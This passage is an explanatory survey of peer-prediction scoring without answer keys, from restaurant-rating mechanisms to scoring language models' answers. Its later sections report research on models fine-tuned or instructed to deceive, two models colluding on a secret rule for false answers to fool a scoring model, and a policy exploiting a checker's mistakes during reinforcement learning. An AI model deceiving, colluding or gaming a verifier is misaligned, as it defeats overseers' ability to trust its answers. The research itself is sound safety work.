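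Liu and Chen suggest moving the base rate away from one half by adding questions with known answers. If half of 200 studies would replicate, adding 50 that have already failed to replicate lowers the share to 40%. The forecasters must not recognise the added studies. If they did, they would be unusually accurate on those studies, and error rates would no longer be the same across questions.

Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Readers tend to judge a study by the same features, such as a small sample or a surprising claim, and when these mislead everyone, the scheme rewards the mistake. Even a few replications would help if the organiser chose the studies at random, because she could use them to check the reference's error rates. If she repeated only the cheapest studies, the rates she found might not apply to the rest.

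## How can honest answers be rewarded when there is no truth to check?

Surrogate scoring can make honesty a forecaster's best choice whatever other people do, but only if the organiser has many similar questions, each with a true answer. There is no such answer when a booking site asks diners whether they enjoyed a restaurant, or when a journal editor asks referees whether a paper is interesting. The organiser can still use peer prediction, but it usually guarantees only that honesty is a person's best choice if the others are honest too.

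Simply paying people for matching answers can reward dishonesty. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer likes it with probability 0.85 if it is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Someone who dislikes it still believes that the next buyer will like it with probability 0.54. If she earns a dollar for matching that buyer's honest answer, she does best to say she liked the product.

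### Turning an answer into a forecast

The scheme that Miller and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2005 also compares Ann's answer with a peer's, but in a different way.

1. Ann reports what she observed, "high" or "low".
2. The organiser works out how likely a peer is to say "high", given Ann's report.
3. The organiser scores this forecast against the peer's actual report, using a strictly proper rule.

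Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and each diner independently has a "high" experience with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Overall, 55% of experiences are high. The chance that an honest peer says "high" is

(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²)/0.55 = 0.664 if Ann's experience was high, and
(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7)/0.45 = 0.411 if it was low.

Because the scores are payments, it is convenient to flip the sign of the logarithmic rule so that higher is better. If Ann's experience was high, she expects

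0.664 log 0.664 + 0.336 log 0.336 = −0.639 from saying "high"
0.664 log 0.411 + 0.336 log 0.589 = −0.768 from saying "low".

If Ann's experience was low, she earns −0.677 by answering honestly and −0.810 by lying. Honesty is better for the same reason as under any strictly proper rule. The organiser uses her answer to submit a forecast on her behalf, and if she answers honestly, that forecast is the one she believes. She doesn't have to calculate any probabilities, but she has to trust the organiser's calculation.

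The organiser can also pay for effort. Someone who reports "high" without visiting the restaurant expects −0.716 points, while someone who visits and reports honestly expects −0.656. At $6 a point, the 0.06-point difference is worth $0.36, enough to cover $0.30 of effort. Adding $6.54 to every payment makes them all non-negative without changing the incentives. Miller and colleagues prove that a large enough payment per point can cover any fixed cost of effort.

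The scheme requires the organiser to know how common good restaurants are and how often diners enjoy each kind, and Ann must agree with those figures. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from old ratings, for instance by sorting past products into nine types, from those that about 10% of raters liked to those that about 90% did. If raters have their own views about these frequencies, the organiser can ask for those views too, preferably before the raters try the product, because trying it may affect their memory of what they expected.

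### Why constant answers pay more

Honesty is a *Nash equilibrium* of this scheme, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. But the restaurant example has other equilibria.

| What everyone does | Average score | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | −0.656 | $2.60 |
| Always says "high" | −0.410 | $4.08 |
| Always says "low" | −0.530 | $3.36 |
| Says the opposite of what she observed | −0.668 | $2.53 |

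If Ann's peer always says "high", Ann earns −0.410 by saying "high" and −0.889 by saying "low", so she says "high" even after a terrible meal. If everybody always says "high", each person earns $1.48 more than by reporting honestly and saves the effort of visiting. Raising the payments to encourage effort also raises the reward for always saying "high".

With two people and one question, no choice of scoring rule can fix this. Let *x* be the chance that the peer says "high". Ann's expected payment for each answer is a straight line in *x*. For honesty to be best, the line for "high" must be above the other at x = 0.664 and below it at x = 0.411, so the lines cross in between. (Under the logarithmic rule they cross at 0.539, and Ann says "high" whenever she thinks *x* is above that.) If Ann always picks the answer with the higher expected payment, her payment follows the higher line, which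 bends upwards at the crossing. Her payment is therefore highest at x = 0 or x = 1, where the peer always gives the same answer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, credit this result to Jurca and Faltings, who proved it in 2005.

This problem can be fixed with more participants. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) compare each person's answer with everyone else's. They choose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which answers depend on what people saw. They then modify the scheme so that honesty also pays more than everyone giving the same answer regardless of what they saw. The organiser still has to know the probabilities. One answer must also be more common than the other, because otherwise a group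 that swaps the two can't be told apart from an honest one.

Miller and colleagues instead propose funding each person's payment from another participant's. The payments then sum to zero, so the whole group can't gain by colluding. But honest people also average zero, and a group that always says "high" still avoids the effort of forming a judgment.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for answer *k* is

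log(actual share who say *k* / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

so an answer scores well if it is commoner than people predicted. A second score rewards the predictions themselves. If a person predicts a share yₖ for each answer and the actual shares are xₖ, she earns the sum of xₖ log(yₖ/xₖ), which is highest, at zero, when her predictions are exactly right.

In the restaurant example, because Ann had a good meal, she expects 66.4% of people to say "high". She also knows that people who had a bad meal will predict only 41.1%, so she expects the average prediction to be 57.9%. She therefore expects "high" to be more common than people predict and "low" to be less common. With a large crowd, she expects a score of 0.080 from saying "high" and −0.367 from saying "low". Someone who had a bad meal expects 0.125 from honestly saying "low" and −0.294 from saying "high". If everyone says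 "high" and predicts that everyone will, they each score log 1 = 0, less than the honest average of 0.100.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes the method as a way to score answers about private matters such as opinions and tastes. Respondents must share the same beliefs about the underlying probabilities, but the organiser needn't know those beliefs. Kong and colleagues note that no equilibrium has a higher expected answer score than honesty, though others can tie with it. They also note that the proof that honesty is an equilibrium at all requires infinitely many respondents.

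This rules it out for many practical tasks. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that when students grade each other's work, the number of assignments grows with the number of graders, so each assignment gets only a few grades. A later version of the truth serum works with small groups, but it gives constant answers the maximum possible reward. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking people for predictions is cumbersome, and that people are known to be bad at reasoning about probabilities.

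### Subtracting agreement between unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh ask for nothing except the answers, but they give each person several tasks. As in peer loss, comparing answers to mismatched tasks then measures how much agreement to expect by chance. The organiser secretly picks a bonus task that both people answered and pays Ann

Ann's score goes up by 1 if she and her peer agree on the bonus task, and goes down by 1 if her answer on a second task agrees with her peer's answer on a third.

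In the restaurant example, two honest diners agree about the same restaurant with probability 0.63 and about different restaurants with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Their expected payment is therefore 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125, compared with 1 − 1 = 0 for constant answers.

A short calculation shows why nothing else pays more. With two possible answers, the expected payment is twice the covariance between Ann's answer and her peer's. Let *m* be the share of good restaurants and *J* the Youden index of a person's experience, here 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Let *k* be the probability that she says "high" after a high experience minus the probability that she says it after a low one. If errors are independent, and each person uses the same strategy on every task, the expected payment is

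2m(1 − m) J₁J₂ k₁k₂.

Someone who answers honestly has *k* = 1, someone who always gives the same answer has *k* = 0, and someone who swaps the answers has *k* = −1. Since *k* can't go outside this range, the payment is highest when both people are honest or both swap. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honesty is still the best-paid equilibrium even if people can use a different strategy on each task. The organiser needs to know that people who make an effort do better than chance, which she can check by screening them on tasks with known answers, but she doesn't need to know how accurate each person is.

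The payment also rises with Ann's own *J*, which gives her a reason to look carefully. In their model, someone who makes no effort is guessing, so *J* is zero and so is her expected payment. Raising the payments makes effort more attractive without rewarding constant answers. Everybody saying "high" is still an equilibrium, because Ann can't earn anything by being the only person who looks, but it now pays badly.

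If everyone else always says "high" but Ann has a small chance of being compared with someone trustworthy, her peer's *k* is slightly above zero on average, so honesty pays slightly more than a constant answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honesty with full effort is then "essentially the only equilibrium", even if the organiser doesn't know who the trusted people are. By the formula above, a rare honest peer wouldn't stop a group that swaps its answers, because the average *k* would still be negative. The payments may also have to be very large for a small chance of a trusted peer to motivate real work.

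### When some answers are close to others

When a question has three or more possible answers, paying only for exact matches can reward people for blurring distinctions. Suppose two graders mark essays as poor, good or excellent. For each pair of grades, the table gives the probability that the graders give those grades to the same essay minus the probability that they give them to different essays. Shnayder and colleagues call this the Delta matrix.

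| | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor** | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| **Good** | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **Excellent** | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

An honest pair scores the sum of the diagonal, 0.20. If both graders say "good" whenever they mean "excellent", the four cells in the lower right all count as matches, and the pair scores 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24. Shnayder and colleagues proved that rewarding exact matches makes honesty the highest-scoring strategy when seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for a peer. They found that grades on a large online course platform didn't meet this condition.

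Their *correlated agreement* mechanism counts every pair of answers with a positive entry as a match. Honest graders then earn the sum of the positive entries, here 0.24, and no strategy can earn more. The organiser needs to know only which pairs of answers are positively correlated. If she estimates this from a large number of reports, honesty is still best up to a small error.

Shnayder and colleagues call the guarantee *informed truthfulness*. No strategy earns more than honest reporting, and answering without looking at the task earns strictly less, but other strategies that use what a person saw may earn as much as honesty. In the example, calling excellent essays "good" still earns 0.24. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that honesty is strictly best if no two rows or columns of the matrix have the same pattern of signs. In the example, the rows for "good" and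 "excellent" have the same pattern, so the mechanism gives graders no reason to tell those grades apart.

These methods estimate chance agreement by comparing answers to different tasks, which assumes that the tasks are similar enough. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) relaxes this assumption by using the whole population's answers to estimate how often each pair of answers occurs on each task. It also allows for related questions, such as whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine, where people's answers will agree for reasons other than chance.

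In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen score each person's label against a classifier's prediction for the same item instead of a peer's label. They train the classifier on other people's labels and correct for the noise in those labels. The organiser has to know the base rate and have data describing each item, but most items need only one label. Liu and Chen prove that it is not an equilibrium for everyone to give a constant answer or for everyone to swap their answers.

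### Paying for mutual information

Another way to avoid rewarding empty agreement is to pay people for how much their answers reveal about each other. The *mutual information* between two people's answers is

Σ P(s, t) log[P(s, t)/(P(s)P(t))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers, P(s, t) is the probability that one person says *s* and the other *t* on the same task, and P(s) and P(t) are the overall probabilities of each answer. It is zero if the answers are unrelated or if either person always says the same thing. It also can't increase when someone garbles what she saw, so no strategy earns more than honesty.

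For the restaurant diners, the mutual information is 0.032. This is the difference between the −0.656 that honesty earned in the original scheme and the −0.688 that Ann would earn by forecasting her peer's answer from the overall rate of 55%. Under mutual information, Ann therefore earns a reward only for improving on the base-rate forecast. If everybody always says "high", that forecast is already perfect, so she earns nothing.

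Calculating this directly requires many tasks, because the organiser has to estimate how often each pair of answers occurs. Other measures of dependence can replace the logarithm, and one of them gives the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment of 0.125.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, extend the idea to probability forecasts. They pay for agreement between two people's forecasts on the same question and subtract a function of their agreement on different questions. For a yes/no event with base rate *m*, forecasts q₁ and q₂ have the agreement

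R = q₁q₂/m + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)/(1 − m),

and the logarithmic version of the payment is

1 + log R(same question) − R(different questions).

A diner believes that the restaurant is good with probability 0.727 after a high experience and 0.222 after a low one. If both diners report these probabilities honestly, the payment again averages 0.032. If both always forecast 0.5, *R* is 1 everywhere and they earn nothing. If both always forecast 1, *R* is 2 everywhere and they lose 0.31.

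The organiser must know *m*, and the forecasters' information must be independent given the outcome. Under these assumptions, two similar questions are enough. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, under mild conditions, no set of strategies earns a higher reward than honesty, and only a consistent relabelling of the outcomes can match it.

### Cheap signals and shared mistakes

These repairs remove the reward for constant answers, but people can also coordinate on something that varies between tasks and takes no effort to see. Suppose students grade essays as "high" or "low", half the essays run over a page, and length has nothing to do with quality. The students agree to say "high" for long essays and "low" for short ones. Their grades always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones, so the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme pays them 0.5, four times as much as honest graders with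 the diners' accuracy would earn. Under a scheme that pays by mutual information, they earn 0.693 instead of 0.032. A student who instead reads the essays and reports honestly earns zero, so nobody gains by leaving the arrangement.

Shnayder and colleagues credit this objection to Gao and others (2016). The truth serum resists this trick because students who all know the arrangement can predict the answer exactly, so the answer is no more common than they predicted. A classifier with access to an essay's length doesn't prevent the trick, since it would learn to grade by length too.

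Shared mistakes cause trouble here, as they do in surrogate scoring. If Ann enjoyed her meal but thinks a critic's bad review has lowered the chance that her peer says "high" to 0.4, below the crossing point of 0.539, the original scheme pays her more for saying "low". Miller and colleagues compare such a person to the "yes-man" who reports what he expects his boss to think in a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast. No scoring rule can fully separate what the yes-man saw from what he knows about his boss.

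Their remedy is to ask more specific questions. An economist on a mixed panel may have a good idea of what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the form asks separately about the proposal's quality as economics and as computer science, she can report both opinions instead of letting one distort the other. This works only if nothing else she knows helps predict the other reviewers' answers.

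Random pairing is a partial defence against collusion. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the peers after the reports are in, so that two friends can't count on being compared. But this doesn't stop students from agreeing to grade by length, because that strategy works whoever their peer is. The organiser could also look for suspicious patterns and ask an outside expert to check them, though grades based on length may just look like unusually good agreement.

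### Checking some answers

Gao and others suggest checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had already objected that this wastes a great deal of effort at the scale needed. In the essay example, suppose reading an essay carefully costs a student $0.30 of effort and gives the right grade 75% of the time, while grading by length is right half the time. If the organiser checks 5% of grades and pays a bonus for each checked grade that is right, the bonus must be more than $24 to make careful reading worthwhile, because careful reading raises the chance of being right by 0.25, and 0.05 × 0.25 × $24 = $0.30.

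Suppose she also pays $3 a point for agreement on the other 95%, using the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme. If everyone else grades by length, a student who starts reading loses about $1.43 per essay in agreement payments, on top of the effort. The bonus would have to be more than $138 to make reading worthwhile. Once students are coordinating on a signal that takes little effort, paying for agreement weakens the incentive to read that the checks provide. An organiser who can afford regular checks may do better to base payment on those alone. This doesn't help with questions of taste, where there is nothing to check against.

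Risk aversion can distort reports here too, and so can a prize for reaching a threshold score. Miller and colleagues suggest letting the score set the chance of winning a fixed prize, so a higher expected score means a higher chance of winning. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) seeks a stronger property, that honesty is at least as likely as lying to exceed any given score. It mainly considers schemes that average simple agreement scores, because the property is harder to achieve with complicated ones.

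### Do people find the honest equilibrium?

Experiments have had mixed results. In one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, Gao and others (2014) paid some participants by the original peer-prediction scheme and others a flat fee. According to Kong and colleagues, those with the flat fee told the truth more often, even though the scheme is meant to encourage honesty. We would expect this result if people noticed that other strategies pay better than honesty under the scheme.

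Kong and colleagues offer two reasons for caution. Participants only had to report a signal that the experimenters had shown them, which took little effort, so the flat fee wasn't at a disadvantage. They also saw the payments but weren't told that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real survey company would probably explain. Miller and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people learned that honesty was best under a proper scoring rule, but only with training and feedback.

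Uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem in a 2014 study by Faltings and others, which Shnayder and colleagues cite. That study offered many possible answers, which may have made it harder for people to settle on the same one. In a separate paper, Shnayder and others simulated participants who gradually move towards strategies that have paid well. Honesty was much more stable under schemes that make it the best-paid equilibrium. This supports the multi-task repairs, though simulated learners may not behave like people.

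None of these results shows that a flat fee is enough when finding the answer takes work. On the news site Slashdot, users earned "karma" points for moderating comments, whatever rating they gave. Miller and colleagues report that the staff sometimes saw ratings arrive faster than anyone could have read the comments, and called it "vote dumping".

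## Does scoring by agreement work for language models?

Some peer-prediction schemes ask people for probabilities, which many people find hard to supply. Language models can supply them more easily because they assign a probability to every possible text. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses these probabilities to score models' answers without an answer key. In most of the paper's tests, the scores separated honest answers from deliberately false ones, but they were much less reliable for telling whether an answer was correct. Other studies show that language models often agree because they make the same mistakes.

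### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Suppose two language models, Alice and Bob, have answered the same question separately, and a third model scores Alice's answer.

1. The scoring model reads the question, and a program records the log-probability that it gives to Bob's exact answer.
2. The scoring model reads the question together with Alice's answer, and the program records the new log-probability of Bob's answer.
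3. Alice's score is the increase from step 1 to step 2:

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

The participants take turns in each role, and a participant's total is the sum of its scores over all pairs and scoring models. In both steps, the prompt also includes Bob's answers to three earlier questions, so the scoring model has examples of his style before it sees Alice's answer.

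If the scoring model's probabilities are accurate, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers. In the restaurant example, an honest diner therefore averages 0.032, as before. A diner who always reports the opposite of what she observed averages −0.099, provided the scoring model's probabilities are computed as if her reports were honest.

### What the two theorems guarantee

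In both theorems, each participant has a "personal answer", the answer it would give if it were honest. The first theorem also assumes that all the participants and scoring models share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of personal answers is. Under these assumptions, Qiu and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score on average. If everyone else is honest, a false answer can only make Bob's answer harder to predict, and the expected loss in score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

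As in the classical schemes, an equilibrium only ensures that no model gains by lying on its own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. Two strong models could, for example, agree on a secret rule that picks a false answer to each question. If the scoring model can't work out the rule but has seen that their answers always match, it can easily predict each answer from the other, and both models score well.

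The second theorem drops the shared prior, which is unrealistic for models trained on different data. It assumes instead that the priors of the participants and scoring models are independent draws from one population. It also needs two bounds: *I*, on how much one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and *L*, on how far two priors can differ in the log-probability they give to an answer. If there are *A* possible answers, then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by lying alone, as long as the number of participants and the number of scoring models are each at least

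(16(I + L)/ε) log((I + L)/ε + A/δ).

These numbers can be very large. Suppose a question has four options and nobody gives any of them a probability below 1%, whatever another participant has answered. Both bounds are then at most log 97, or about 4.6. Keeping the possible gain below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 7,500 participants and 7,500 scoring models. (The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise the numbers further.) Qiu and colleagues used far fewer in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't guarantee honesty in the pools they tested, though it does explain why a larger and more varied pool should help.

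Even a perfect guarantee would cover only honesty. A model that honestly reports a wrong answer can earn a high score if other models have the same wrong answer.

### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested the score as a training signal on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They reworded the questions so that all required free-form answers, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

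They first fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 false answers to make it deceptive. To repair it, they collected answers from four other copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, scored the answers. They then built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and used them for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

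The training recovered most of the model's lost accuracy. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues also built pairs using a language-model judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The small model's peer-prediction scores worked better than ratings from either the same model or Mistral-7B, which is about 50 times larger.

This is a good result for such a weak scoring model, but three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so scoring by agreement with the majority favored honest answers. The training also restored abilities that Llama already had, and it made little difference to a Llama that hadn't been made deceptive. Qiu and colleagues fixed the pairs before training began, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which ones the scoring model overrated, as a model trained by reinforcement learning could.

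### Why a weaker scoring model can do better

Qiu and colleagues tested how well the scores detect deception by giving copies of one model either honest or deceptive instructions. These participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the scoring models had 135 million to 7 billion. Peer prediction generally detected deception better as the participants became larger relative to the scoring model, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. The language-model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size.

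The restaurant example shows how a weaker scoring model could help. If the scoring model can already determine that the restaurant is good, and diners make their mistakes independently, Ann's report doesn't improve its prediction of what her peer will say, so she scores zero whether or not she is honest. Her honesty affects her score only when the model has to rely on her report. Qiu and colleagues give a similar explanation, comparing the scoring model to a juror who can't work out the case without an informant.

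The pattern is less regular in another of their tests, which measured how often an honest answer outscored a deceptive one from the same model. Random scores would give 50%. A scoring model with 360 million parameters reached 80% on answers from Qwen2.5-3B, but Qwen2.5-7B did just as well on answers from a model less than a quarter of its size. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 44% on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The choice of scoring model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the size gap.

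Peer prediction was less reliable at identifying correct answers. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of scoring model or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency between answers | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
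| 1B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The low values can't come mainly from correlating a continuous score with a yes/no outcome, which is the explanation Qiu and colleagues give. If half the answers were correct, a normally distributed score that separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness. Their explanation also doesn't account for why the larger scoring models gave higher scores to wrong answers.

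Shared mistakes are one possible explanation. Suppose the scoring model can solve a question that contains a trap, but expects other models to fall for the trap 20% of the time, and Alice and Bob always fall for it together. If Alice answers correctly, the probability that Bob is right rises from 0.8 to 1, and she scores 0.22. If she falls for the trap, the probability that Bob is wrong rises from 0.2 to 1, and she scores 1.61. A scoring model that can't solve the question may consider both answers equally likely beforehand, and then the mistake scores no higher than the correct answer.

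Scores averaged over many questions track accuracy better than scores on individual answers. Across subjects, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. The scores may therefore help rank models in technical subjects, though they are a poor guide to individual answers.

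### When several participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the scoring model, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With the 360-million-parameter scoring model, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. In every group, a participant that switched from honesty to deception generally lowered its own score.

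Two further tests suggest that the method does more than reward similarity to an honest majority. One used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families. The other included a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive. Weaker scoring models again did better in both tests.

The deceptive models in these tests answered separately, so they had no chance to agree on a lie. Models that learn to coordinate could be much harder to catch, especially if they all train on the same score.

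### Nine judges with the same blind spots

Developers often ask several language models to judge an answer and take a majority vote, hoping that the models' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. On the main dataset, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

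The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *c*, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)c times what it would be if they were independent. Their votes are therefore worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)c)

independent ones, which for nine judges is 2.18. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

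The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, because models from the same company were only slightly more alike than models from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

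Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. They were worth 1.99 votes when choosing the better of two responses, a different task where the correct choice was more clearly defined. Newer models may behave differently.

Kohli also tried estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, which is a version of learning from agreement. The resulting weighted vote was right 70.7% of the time on the main dataset, slightly less often than a simple majority. Shared mistakes distort these estimates, as they do with human labellers.

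### Rewarding the majority answer

Agreement can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. This works well when wrong answers are scattered. If the correct answer appears 30% of the time and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the label is usually right even though most of the answers are wrong. But if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to become the label.

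Training then strengthens whichever answer was most common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this training with a penalty β for moving away from the current policy. A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 35% of the time. With β = 1, three full updates raise the wrong answer to 93% and reduce the correct one to 4%. Actual training steps are smaller, but the paper proves that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 if the same answer stays in the majority and every step makes it more likely.

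In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as or slightly better than rewards from the answer key. Then accuracy on separate test problems fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

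The share of correct rewards can fall a long way even if the labels get no worse. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and so correctly earned zero. If training made every answer match its label, all the rewards would be 1 and only 37% would be correct. In the terms used for verifiers, *a* would rise towards 1 on every question with a wrong label.

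This doesn't explain the worst collapses. He and colleagues trained seven models with deliberately aggressive settings, and the share of correct rewards fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Nearly all the majority answers must therefore have become wrong, which violates the theorem's assumption that they never change. Changes learned on one problem probably affected the answers to others. Training on random sets of 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse within 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did.

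An early improvement doesn't show that the labels are right. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. Training on these problems still improved the model's results on two other sets of math problems. They suggest that training made the model more decisive in general, which helped on problems where its most common answer was already correct.

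Other rewards computed from a model's own outputs have similar problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty about each word led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

### What a little outside checking adds

A few independent checks can show whether agreement is trustworthy. At the 9.1% error rate in Kohli's study, checking 50 random unanimous verdicts would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. Someone who believed the 0.02% figure would expect to find none.

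Qiu and colleagues also suggest checking candidate scoring models for peer prediction on a small set of questions with known answers. In their results, the correlation between score and correctness was negative for two scoring models, at −0.16 for one with 7 billion parameters and −0.04 for one with 3 billion. With 400 labelled answers, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to reject the 7-billion-parameter model. Rejecting the 3-billion-parameter model would take over 2,000 labelled answers.

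During training, partial checking can provide much of the benefit of an answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that tests majority answers with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with true labels. In another study, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems but not when they chose them at random. Random checks are still the right way to measure an error rate, so a developer may need targeted checks as well as random ones.

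Even a poor outside verifier can be useful if its verdicts don't decide the answer on their own. Gupta and Joshi cite one whose accepted answers were correct only 25–39% of the time. Using its verdicts to give some votes more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers it rejected made results worse.

A model can sometimes check its own answers, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues tried this with a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting the checker's mistakes, but it recovered and stayed above one half while true performance kept rising. The instruction-tuned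 version improved from just over 60% to over 80% and worked with both checking prompts they tried, while the base version worked with only one.

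## How does a noisy verifier change what reinforcement learning reaches?

Random errors need not change a language model's best answer, even though they move a forecaster's best report from *p* to *r*. If a verifier has *a* = *b* = 0.3, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one receives 0.3. Cai and colleagues give the general rule that an answer's expected reward is *a* plus *J* times its true reward. As long as *J* is positive, a policy maximizes its expected reward by putting all its probability on correct answers, just as it would with a perfect verifier.

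In practice, training with a noisy verifier often ends with lower accuracy. Noise slows learning, so the policy improves less in a fixed number of steps. With noise, a common penalty in the training objective can also make a less accurate policy optimal.

### A weaker signal

Let *p* now be the probability that the policy answers a given question correctly. Its expected reward is *r* = *a* + *Jp*. Changing the model's parameters changes *p* but not *a* or *J*, so the gradient of *r* is *J* times the gradient of *p*. On average, random errors therefore shrink the update to *J* times its original size without changing its direction.

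El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that this factor is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, noise also changes that standard deviation, so the factor becomes

J √[p(1 − p)/(r(1 − r))].

A verifier with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 has *J* = 0.7. The factor is 0.70 when the policy is right half the time, 0.45 when it is right 5% of the time, and 0.36 when it is right 95% of the time. It is smaller in the last two cases because the verifier's mistakes cause most of the variation in the rewards, and GRPO divides by that variation.

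The signal is also noisier as well as smaller. If the policy gives eight wrong answers to a question, a perfect verifier rejects them all and GRPO makes no update. With *a* = 0.1, there is a 57% chance that the verifier accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that answer a weight of +2.65 and makes it more likely. These accidental updates cancel out on average, since every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. But they obscure the useful signal, and at 5% accuracy training needs roughly five times as many samples to compensate.

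### Learning, drift and collapse

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for how the share of wrong answers, *w* = 1 − *p*, changes during GRPO training. In the simplest version, the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of a wrong answer.

1. The verifier accepts a correct answer with a probability *J* higher than a wrong one. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ = √(r(1 − r)), correct answers have an average weight J/σ higher than wrong ones.
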